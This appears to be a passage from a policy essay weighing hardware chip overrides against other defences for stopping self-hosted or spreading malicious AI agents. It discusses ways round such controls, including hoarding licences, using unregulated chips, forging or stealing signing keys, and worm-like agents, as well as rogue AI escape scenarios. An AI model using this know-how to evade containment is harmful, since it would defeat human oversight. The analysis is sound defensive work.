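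Owners can hoard more easily with the firmware version, because its licences are files they can store. A power cut destroys only the rest of the current licence. Petrie proposes that the authoriser issue no more licences until the chip supplies signed evidence that it has used the earlier ones. For the hardware version, engineers could cap the allowance at, say, two days of full-speed work, though a lightly used chip could still make that last several weeks.

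A clock would solve this directly, because the licence would expire on a set date whether or not the owner had used it. O'Gara and colleagues list elapsed time among the things a chip could meter, along with energy, memory traffic and arithmetic operations. The clock would need its own power source, and engineers would have to stop the owner from slowing or resetting it. Petrie chose to count work partly because chips already do so.

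### Chips without the switch

Licence rules don't affect chips made without the override. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total computing power ever sold will grow at about the same rate. Two years after a mandate began, the total would be 2.5², or 6.25, times what it was at the start, so chips made before the mandate would account for 16% of it. After four years, their share would be 2.6%.

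If total computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, chips made before the mandate would still have 44% of it after two years and 20% after four. Their share would shrink faster than growth alone implies, because owners scrap old chips and new ones are better suited to agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the older chips would have less than 5% of it after two years.

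These shares would be a poor measure of what the override missed among self-hosted agents, because an agent needs only one chip. In the self-replication experiments, the most successful open-weight model ran on a single A100, a chip Nvidia had launched six years earlier, in 2020. The shares would be a reasonable measure for a government worried about the training of enormous models, which takes thousands of chips at once.

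*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the override had become mandatory on new chips at that point, the existing chips might supply only 2.6% of the world's AI computing power four years later. But there would still be nearly 20 million of them, minus any that had failed or been thrown away. An owner who wanted to avoid the override could buy one of these used chips instead of attacking a security block.

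Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies can already shut down a customer's agent on their own servers, so a mandated override would have its best coverage on the chips where it is least needed.

The override would also arrive late. Ansari repeats an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips carried them. If a legislature ordered work to begin at the end of 2026, the first chips with the override would go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Until then, makers would keep selling chips without it. If the computing power of those chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 4 to 39 times as large by then as when work began.

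Consumer graphics cards widen the gap. The best open-weight models that fit on one card are a year or less behind the strongest models of any kind, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions of these models at home (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

Old hardware also becomes more useful as models improve. Gomes cites Stanford University figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware prices fell about 30% a year, which would only have halved the cost over that period. Much of the rest must have come from smaller models and better software, which anyone can install on an old card. A graphics card bought before the mandate could therefore run a more dangerous agent each year.

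Chips made outside the mandate's reach are another gap. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, so foreign chips would not yet support a rival on equal terms, though they would easily support a few thousand agents. Ansari expects chipmaking to become less concentrated between about 2032 and 2036, which would make a mandate harder to enforce at roughly the time an override begun now would become common.

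Supporters can reasonably reply to much of this that the most dangerous agents of 2034 may need the chips of 2034, and that defenders with newer agents may be able to handle whatever runs on an old A100. The override would then cover the cases that matter most. But if models that fit on a home graphics card continue to trail the best models by only a year, this reply holds for each new capability for only about a year.

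### Finding the right chips

Before the authoriser can order a targeted halt, someone must notice the attack, trace it to a machine and match the machine to a chip. Ma and Forzani leave detection out of their design as a separate, unsolved research problem. Detection could easily take longer than the licence lasts. OpenAI took about three weeks after the first alert to halt agents on its own computers.

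A physical search for the chip would be hopeless. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well governments could find hidden data centres of different sizes. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s, which draws 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. One automated method found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and looks like any other building with air conditioning. A single H100, with its share of the server, draws about as much power as a small electric heater.

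A default-off design avoids this search because the chip must request a licence wherever it is. The authoriser needs to know the chip's identity but not its location. A random nonce does not identify the chip, so the authoriser would need another reliable way to do so, such as the device number that Petrie's firmware version puts in every licence. It would also need a register of who owned each chip.

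Such a register would be fairly complete for big owners but much less complete for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were somewhere in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. The study excluded consumer graphics cards.

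*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments locate existing chip stockpiles and require new chips to prove their location before they run. It also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. These measures would make targeting much easier, mainly because far fewer people could host an agent themselves. The importer who relied on her own machine would have to rent one from a company that could switch it off.

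Even a perfect register would not show what a chip was doing. A renewal request shows that the chip is in use, but a malicious owner's request looks the same as a hospital's. Investigators would have to trace the attack back from the victim, which Hugging Face's staff could not do in July.

An agent that spreads over stolen machines is even harder to handle, because the chips belong to its victims. Guan and colleagues point out that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Halting a stolen chip therefore deprives the attacker of nothing they paid for, while the victim loses a working computer. The victim might accept this for a day to stop hosting a worm, but a firm that depended on the chip to run its own security software might not.

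The authoriser might not have to halt every infected machine, since most copies in the worm experiment relied on another machine's graphics processor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this arrangement can also make a worm harder to stop, because the worm survives the loss of the attacker's own computer if enough captured machines can run the model. The paper also notes that Guan and colleagues did not try to make their worm stealthy, so a criminal version could be harder to find.

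Any infected chips the authoriser missed would restart the spread. Suppose there are 4,096 copies, each on its own accelerator, and the authoriser instantly halts 90% of them. If the remaining 410 double every hour, they will be back to 4,096 in 3.3 hours. Halting 99% would add another 3.3 hours. At the worm's slower pace, defenders would have about four days after a 90% halt and eight days after a 99% halt, enough time to patch many machines.

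A targeted halt works against a fast agent only if investigators find nearly every copy, and they won't know how many they have missed. If the agent were spreading faster than they could find it, the authoriser would be tempted to order a general halt, which would stop the victims' chips too. With daily licences and renewals spread evenly, only a quarter of the chips would have stopped six hours after that order. Copies on old chips, foreign chips and most home computers would keep running and could spread again once the halt ended.

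### If someone can forge the signature

A chip sold in 2029 may still be in use in 2035, with the same public key wired into it. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. The usual remedy is to switch to methods that should resist quantum computers, many of which depend on mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

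That choice became less comfortable in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that one of its models had found for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that it does not break the American standards, which include a lattice-based signature called ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods. NIST, which sets the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. The news site The Record reported that separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use had led American officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

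An engineer who has to choose a signature method now, for a circuit that nobody can alter later, could therefore choose wrongly, though this doesn't mean that anyone can forge a chip licence today. Ansari notes that when a method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. But a broken lock on the old chip gives owners little reason to pay for a new one.

What a forger could do depends on the form of override. In a default-off chip, a forged licence would let the chip run, so the override would not work against anyone who had one. Honest owners would still need the authoriser's permission every day. A forged off signal would be worse, because it would let a criminal or a hostile state shut down other people's chips. Adding an off signal to reduce the delay would also add this danger.

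Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip, with different signature methods, some of them quantum-resistant. Someone who could forge one kind of licence would still have to forge the others. Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen or broken key would not unlock them all.

Some blocks could avoid public-key signatures. In one variant, each block shares a secret key with the authoriser, so the authoriser would have to guard an enormous collection of keys. In another, which uses no cryptography, the manufacturer stores 10,000 secret random bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block selects 50 of the bits and the authoriser has to supply their values.

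Every licence of this last kind reveals some of the secret. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know half the bits and would have to guess only 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying all the combinations would take about a year. To make the secret last five years, Petrie would renew these licences monthly instead of daily. If a breakthrough defeated the other blocks, the chip would still have a lock, but the average delay before a refusal took effect would rise from 12 hours to about 15 days.

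## Which other defences work without the owner's help?

Several other defences also work without the owner's cooperation. If they all failed, a chip halt would be the only defence left, and it would be valuable even if it took effect half a day late. The table compares seven of these other defences with a targeted halt. The speeds are rough because most depend on how quickly people agree to act.

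| Defence | Who acts | What they must know | Speed | Other damage | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and isolating targets | The target's staff | Their own weaknesses | Minutes to isolate a machine, hours to weeks to patch | Interrupted services | Nobody knows of the flaw, or staff neglect it |
| Revoking stolen credentials | Whoever issued them | Which ones the agent holds | Minutes | Breaks other programs that use them | The agent has obtained more |
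| Cutting the network connection | Internet provider | The machine's real address | Minutes to days | Cuts off everyone who shares the line | The owner hides the address or uses another connection |
| Closing rented servers and payment accounts | Hosting companies and banks | Which accounts serve the agent | Hours to days | Little, if they pick the right accounts | The agent needs neither, or its owner opens new ones |
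| Remote clean-up | Police with a warrant | Which computers are infected and how to command the malware | Months | Little, after testing | The malware accepts no such command |
| Seizing the machine | Police with a warrant | Where it is | Days to months | The household loses its computers | The owner is abroad, or copies exist elsewhere |
| Defensive AI agents | The target's staff | What an attack looks like | Seconds to minutes | A mistake can cause an outage | The agent misjudges the situation |
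| Targeted chip halt | Authoriser | Which chip runs the agent | About 12 hours on average with daily licences | Stops everything else on the chip | The chip has no override, or nobody can identify it |

Staff can patch their own network without knowing anything about the attacker, including whether the agent runs in a data centre or a bedroom. Cutting a connection, raiding a house or halting a chip requires someone to trace the agent first. Investigators who know enough for a targeted halt will often know enough to cut the connection or raid the house instead.

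### Defending the target

The best recent evidence on ordinary defence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that advises organisations on computer security. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, and said that good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

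According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers no new abilities. They worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

This is strong evidence against the claim that outside defences reliably fail. But the NCSC can't count attacks that nobody noticed, and good practice protects only the organisations that follow it. Suppose good practice stops 95% of attempts, 60% of organisations follow it, and every attempt on the others succeeds. Then 43% of all attempts succeed, and 40 of those percentage points come from the organisations that don't follow it. By adopting good practice, those organisations could remove most of the danger without anyone gaining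 an override switch.

Stolen credentials are one of the familiar weaknesses. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Most used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Whoever issued a password or key can cancel it in minutes, wherever the agent is running. Cancelling it comes too late if the agent has already used it to create its own accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

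An organisation can secure its own systems well and still be vulnerable through a supplier. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a compromise affecting customers of a ConnectWise cloud backup service, which gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. Victims rely on backups to recover from an attack, so this kind of intrusion can breach their defences and also weaken their ability to recover.

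AI also helps people find and fix flaws before attackers use them. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and as of 3 November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

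Patches protect only the machines on which someone installs them. The Record reports that the NCSC expects a "patch wave", in which organisations will have to install a rush of updates across all their systems. An update can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. An organisation that takes a month to install the update may be in more danger than it was before the release.

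On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The newer model's median cost was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

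The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency wants organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). None of the advice is new, but the agency now thinks risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, as fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* explains.

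OpenAI can still cut off an attacker who uses either of those models. Once open-weight models are equally capable, no company will be able to cut off an attacker who runs one, and November's reassuring finding may no longer hold for self-hosted agents. If open-weight models catch up as quickly as they have in the past, they could reach that level within a year.

Protecting the targets of an agent that spreads slows the copies that survive, which a halt does not do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a worked example in which malicious instructions pass between two kinds of AI agent. Neither kind could sustain the spread alone, but together they multiply the number of infections by 1.092 each round, so 1,000 infections become about 2,400 after ten rounds.

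Isolating the agents and preventing the instructions from persisting cuts the average number of successors per copy to 0.381, so 1,000 infections shrink to about one after seven rounds. These figures are illustrative, but any outbreak dies out if each copy produces fewer than one successor on average, even if defenders never find every copy. Halting 90% of the copies once, by contrast, leaves the rest multiplying as fast as before.

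*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if society could protect targets well enough to stop a superintelligence at the moment it tried to do harm, even open-source AI would no longer threaten humanity's survival, whoever was running it. That would be very difficult, because society would have to protect people's computers and also protect people themselves from physical harm, such as an engineered disease.

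### Cutting off or seizing the attacker's machine

An internet provider can disconnect a customer in minutes, whatever chip the customer owns. The agent would keep running, but it could no longer attack anyone over the internet. Finding the right customer is harder, because attackers often send their traffic through relays (other people's computers or rented servers), so a victim may see only the relay's address. The 102 addresses that the FBI published in December help organisations block known sources, but an attacker can move to new ones.

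The owner can also reconnect through a mobile phone, and the provider may cut off a whole family to stop one machine. If the machine has a default-off chip, a lasting disconnection would eventually stop the chip too, even if nobody knew which chip it was, because the chip couldn't request a licence. But the owner could get around this as well by sending the request through a phone.

The owner of a self-hosted agent may still rent servers to relay traffic, host fake websites or store stolen files. The companies renting out these servers can close the owner's accounts, which interrupts the attack until the owner opens new ones. Banks can freeze the accounts that receive stolen money, which works against fraud but not against spying or sabotage.

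Removing the attacker's software from public websites has worked badly. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed control panels for ARTEX, the criminal hacking harness, from June to late November 2026. About 90% first appeared after the developer withdrew the software on 8 October, though some belonged to researchers.

Seizing the machine is slow, but police can arrest the owner at the same time, whereas a chip halt leaves a malicious owner free to buy a second-hand chip the next day. ThreatRoundup reports that people still chose the targets and supervised the agents in the attacks the FBI described. An arrest could therefore end a campaign even if copies of the software survived.

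### The PlugX clean-up

Police can also remove hostile software from computers whose owners don't know it is there. Hackers working for the Chinese government used a program called PlugX to control other people's computers and steal information. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia discovered the server the hackers used to control the infected machines, and French police had taken it over by July 2024, Courthouse News reports. The program accepted commands from that server, including one to delete itself.

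The FBI tested the command and confirmed that it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect information from them. In August 2024 it obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. According to the Justice Department, the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Most owners didn't know their machines were infected, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers.

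A targeted halt would have been worse for these owners because it would have stopped their computers from working. The clean-up also required a judge's approval, and it gave the FBI no lasting power over the machines because it relied on a feature of the malware.

The PlugX clean-up was much too slow for an agent that spreads quickly. Sixteen months passed between the discovery of the server and the end of the American operation, whereas the worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment reached half its network in about five days. American warrants also covered only a small share of the infections. PlugX had infected computers in more than 170 countries, according to Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware*, and other governments had to organise their own clean-ups.

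Police may not be able to remove an AI agent the way they removed PlugX. PlugX waited for orders, but a self-hosted agent can plan its own next step and might have no central server for police to capture. A clean-up can still succeed against active resistance, however. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes how the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices even though the hackers who controlled it tried to stop the operation.

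These operations help the victims of an agent that has spread. They are little use against a malicious owner, who could simply reinstall it.

### AI agents as defenders

Software that reacts as fast as the attacking agent would remove much of the delay. Futurescot reports that the NCSC's plan includes "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks as they happen. The agency is building Cyber Shield, a system to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

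David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defensive AI agents were not yet reliable. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but a defending agent often has no such signal, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect. A firewall rule that breaks an important business function can do as much harm as an attack. Martin reports that Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem and wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it.

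The FBI's advice to contain attacks automatically, which Constantin describes, may seem to conflict with this. The NCSC suggests deciding whether to automate an action by considering its reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and how critical the affected system is. By these criteria, software could disconnect one employee's laptop without asking, but automatically disconnecting a hospital's network would be much harder to justify. A general chip halt would be one of the last things to automate, because it has the widest reach and would stop critical systems.

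### RAND's options for a global emergency

A rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival might justify far more destructive measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

One such defence is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy created by exploding nuclear warheads in space. The pulse would induce high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and without setting one off, nobody can know how much equipment would survive.

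Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulses could also wreck the electricity grids that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI.

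An internet shutdown would be less violent. It would aim to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating with one another, and Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

- The largest networks could stop announcing the routes that tell other networks where to send traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all of these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The government could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly.
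- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. It would not stop all of it, because there are more than 1,000 exchanges and many private and satellite links.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

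The remaining option is to use specialised AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. Another would hunt down and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunter could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power, but a hunter independent enough to win might itself escape human control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain highly speculative.

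Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together before a crisis and focus mainly on preventing one. The paper leaves "alternative hardware-based options" to later research and doesn't assess a chip override. A general halt would do much less damage than 150 nuclear explosions, and it could leave the telephone network and the electricity grid running. That comparison is too favourable to the override, however, because the paper excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would usually be better in a smaller emergency.

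An internet shutdown would block an off signal, but it would also cut off licence renewals, so copies of the AI on default-off chips would stop without anyone having to find them. Honest owners' chips would stop too, unless the authoriser had another way to deliver licences.

### The "robot insurgency" exercise

RAND also tested how people might respond to such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which a total of 50 participants played the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

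Participants first learned that an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through systems worldwide.

Their preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for a conflict over Taiwan. Against a rogue AI agent, they would have needed China's help to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both, so they wanted a much faster way to identify who was behind an attack. Halting chips in several countries would raise the same problem, since China might take it for an attack.

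Participants also looked for actions that would be right whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could begin all of these before investigators identified the culprit.

The groups all wanted a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything. Some participants thought the shutdown switches would have to be physically built in, because an attacker might already control the software. This gives some support to a hardware override, although the participants had robots, vehicles and industrial controls in mind rather than AI accelerators. Two groups discussed concerns about security and civil rights.

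Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agent. Their view is weak evidence about the real world, because they were given a scenario in which the agent was everywhere. The exercise is more useful as a record of what experienced people found they lacked.

### When the other defences fail together

If three defences each miss 20% of attacks for unrelated reasons, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three, but if all three miss the same attacks, 20% get through. The case for an override as a last resort therefore depends on situations that defeat many defences at once.

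Some attacks may be too fast for police, internet providers or a chip halt to stop. Some ARTEX intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours. Police can't obtain a warrant and find a house in that time, and an internet provider may not act that quickly either. A chip's daily licence would usually still be valid when such an attack ended, and a malicious owner could block an off signal. Only defences already in place at the target would help against an attack this fast.

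An owner whose government protects them is safe from raids, and local internet providers may refuse to disconnect them. An override has an advantage here, because an authoriser in another country could halt the chip without local cooperation. But a government that shelters hackers can also give them old or domestically made chips without the override, so the halt would work best against owners who had a safe place to operate but little other support. The defences of the systems under attack would still work whether or not the owner had that support.

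An agent working offline can avoid almost every defence in the table. Its owner might have it search downloaded software for flaws or help design a dangerous virus. Because the agent attacks no network, no victim or internet provider would notice it. A default-off chip would still have to request licences, so the authoriser would have a chance to stop the agent when nobody else does.

The authoriser would need a reason to use that chance, such as a tip from an informer. If the informer also knew the address, police could seize the machine, question the owner and find out how far the work had gone. A halt would be the better choice if investigators knew which chip to stop but not where it was, or if they could not get there in time. The authoriser could not halt work on an old chip, or on an exempt consumer card powerful enough for the job.

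The claim that a hardware override is the only defence that works without the owner's help is closest to true for an agent that has spread to a very large number of machines in many countries. Police could not raid them all or obtain warrants everywhere, and revoking credentials would not remove copies that were already running. A targeted halt would also fail, because investigators would have to identify nearly every chip.

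A general halt could stop a large part of the outbreak without that search. But it would have to last until defenders had secured enough machines to contain the copies running on chips without the override. They would have to do this without any AI tools that ran on the halted chips.

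## Weighing a missed emergency against a misused switch

A general halt might slow a worldwide outbreak, but an official could order a halt wrongly, an engineer could cause one by mistake, or an intruder could trigger one. Nobody has made the proposed chips yet, so the evidence about these failures comes from other equipment that sellers could disable after the sale.

### Remote shutdowns of other equipment

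On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder disabled tens of thousands of satellite internet modems across Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect remotely, and reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. The intruder then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data they needed to get online.

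A factory reset could repair a modem, but replacing it was often quicker, so Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat’s satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence and reports that it disrupted military communications at the start of the war.

This closely resembles a hijacked off signal, since the modems executed commands from a trusted source. A chip that checked a signature on every stop order would be harder to hijack, unless the intruder could also reach the signing key. A default-off chip would ignore such commands, but an intruder could still stop it by preventing the authoriser from issuing renewals.

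The Newag case concerns a Polish train maker's own conduct, and Newag disputes the facts. Railtarget reports that the first of eleven Newag trains stopped working in spring 2022. SPS, the independent workshop overhauling them, hired a group of security researchers, Dragon Sector, to find out why they wouldn't start. According to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, the researchers found code that locked a train after it had stood still for ten days, as it would during an overhaul. Later versions waited 21 days and checked whether the train was near a known workshop.

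The locks also disabled trains outside rivals' workshops. Two locked while waiting for a place at SPS, and one batch switched off when passing through Mińsk Mazowiecki station, stranding passengers. One of the researchers told iFixit that Newag had charged about €25,000 to unlock a train.

Newag denies writing the locks. Its *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) argues that the company has no motive to cause breakdowns, since maintenance is only about 5% of its business. Newag has also suggested that competitors tampered with the software. But Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that Poland's computer emergency response team found the researchers' analysis trustworthy, and that Newag concedes in its lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. The concession undermines any suggestion that the researchers added the locks, though it doesn't establish who did.

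If the researchers are right, the train locks resemble an override that a chip maker uses for profit. But the locks were secret, and they followed conditions set in advance, without anyone sending an order. They were also fairly easy to defeat. Dragon Sector unlocked trains by changing stored values, and another operator disconnected the GPS receiver. Petrie's thousands of security blocks would be much harder to bypass, even for an owner whom the maker had wronged.

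One train locked itself on fixed dates every November and December. The researchers left the lock in place because removing it would have required changing the software, and the train could not legally have run on public tracks until the new version was certified. A malicious owner would not have cared about certification, so the lock was most effective against people who obeyed the law.

The largest of these shutdowns was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers' Windows computers a faulty update to its software. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed more than eight million devices. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of the affected product's installations were online again ten days later.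 The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

An override in firmware would carry much the same risk, because the maker would install and repair it through updates. A default-off design in hardware should fail less severely. If daily licences expired evenly through the day, a 78-minute fault in the authoriser's system would stop about 5% of the chips, and each would restart when its next licence arrived. With hourly licences, the same fault would stop all of them.

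In the spring of 2022, many people welcomed the remote locking of combine harvesters that Russian soldiers had taken from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. CNN reported that the soldiers had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million and hauled some of it more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, but could not start the harvesters.

This targeted halt worked even though the thieves had physical possession of the machines. It was unusually easy because the dealer knew exactly which machines were missing and GPS showed where they were. It also served the machines' rightful owner. A self-hosted agent's malicious owner, by contrast, usually owns the hardware legally, and perhaps nobody knows which chip to stop. CNN's source said the thieves were looking for ways around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

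Deere's control over its machines is less popular with people who repair them. iFixit reports that the company has used American copyright law to threaten independent repair shops. Opponents of an override can therefore point out that owners who welcome a lock against thieves may later find it used against themselves.

### Stolen keys and lost keys

In a default-off design, a thief who copies the signing key can sign unlimited licences, and the authoriser might not notice.

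If someone instead destroys every copy of the key, nobody can sign licences. The chips would run out of allowance over the following days, and Petrie warns that they would then be permanently disabled. The authoriser could not solve this by creating a new key, because existing chips accept only the old one. As an illustration, replacing 20 million chips at $25,000 each would cost $500 billion, not counting the work lost in the meantime.

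Protecting against one failure can increase the risk of the other. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of destruction and a 0.1% chance of theft every year, independently of the others. Keeping three copies instead of one cuts the yearly chance of losing the key from 1% to one in a million, but raises the chance that a thief gets it from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

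The authoriser could reduce both risks by splitting the key into five parts, any three of which are enough to sign. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each part, the chance of getting at least three is about 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing the key is the same if each part has a 1% chance of being destroyed, because signing becomes impossible once three are gone. As with the rules for multiple signatures, this assumes that the failures are independent.

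Using separate keys for separate batches of chips would limit the damage from a lost key as well as a stolen one. With 20 batches, one lost key would disable a million chips, costing $25 billion instead of $500 billion. If each of the 20 keys were as likely to be lost as a single key for all the chips, the average yearly loss would be the same, but a total loss would be much less likely.

An attacker could also copy the key and then wipe the authoriser's own copies. Only the attacker could then issue the licences that keep the chips running, so they could charge for each one. Criminals already do something similar when they encrypt a company's files and demand payment to restore them.

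### Would the key be safe from AI attackers?

In the December test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated, hardened company network, which shows how capable an attacker targeting the authoriser could be. AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. It had three separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated computer for privileged administration, protected internal traffic and automated security software.

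In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the models started with network access but no login details, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research zone. Nobody told them how. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, the first model to complete its earlier test, on a small and weakly defended network, did so in April in only 3 of 10 attempts.

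Zero Energy was an easier target than a well-defended authoriser would be. Besides the lack of human defenders, Zorz notes that the institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, and that the systems lacked security patches issued since September. A misconfigured router also let the models appear to be inside the network from the start. Supporters can fairly say that a real attacker might not get that advantage, although Viasat's intruder also got in through a misconfigured device, and Zero Energy's error remained after five months of work by specialists.

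The security-testing company Irregular found clearer limits in the older of the two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a set built on real software and hardware, and none in the most difficult class, Elite. Extracting a key from a good storage device might be more like those challenges than like taking over an office network.

An intruder might be able to misuse the signing key without extracting it. Authorisers would probably keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder with an administrator's powers could still use the module to sign licences, or add a rival's chips to the list of chips to be refused. The authoriser could keep its backup keys on machines with no network connection, but the working key has to be online to sign licences all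 day.

Self-hosted agents may soon have these abilities. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, at least a year before the first chips with an override are likely to go on sale. AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' performance.

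Supporters can reply that the authoriser would be one organisation with one job and could test its own network with the best models before an attacker used them against it. Opponents can answer that it would have to keep out foreign governments as well as criminals for as long as the chips were in use.

### A break-even test

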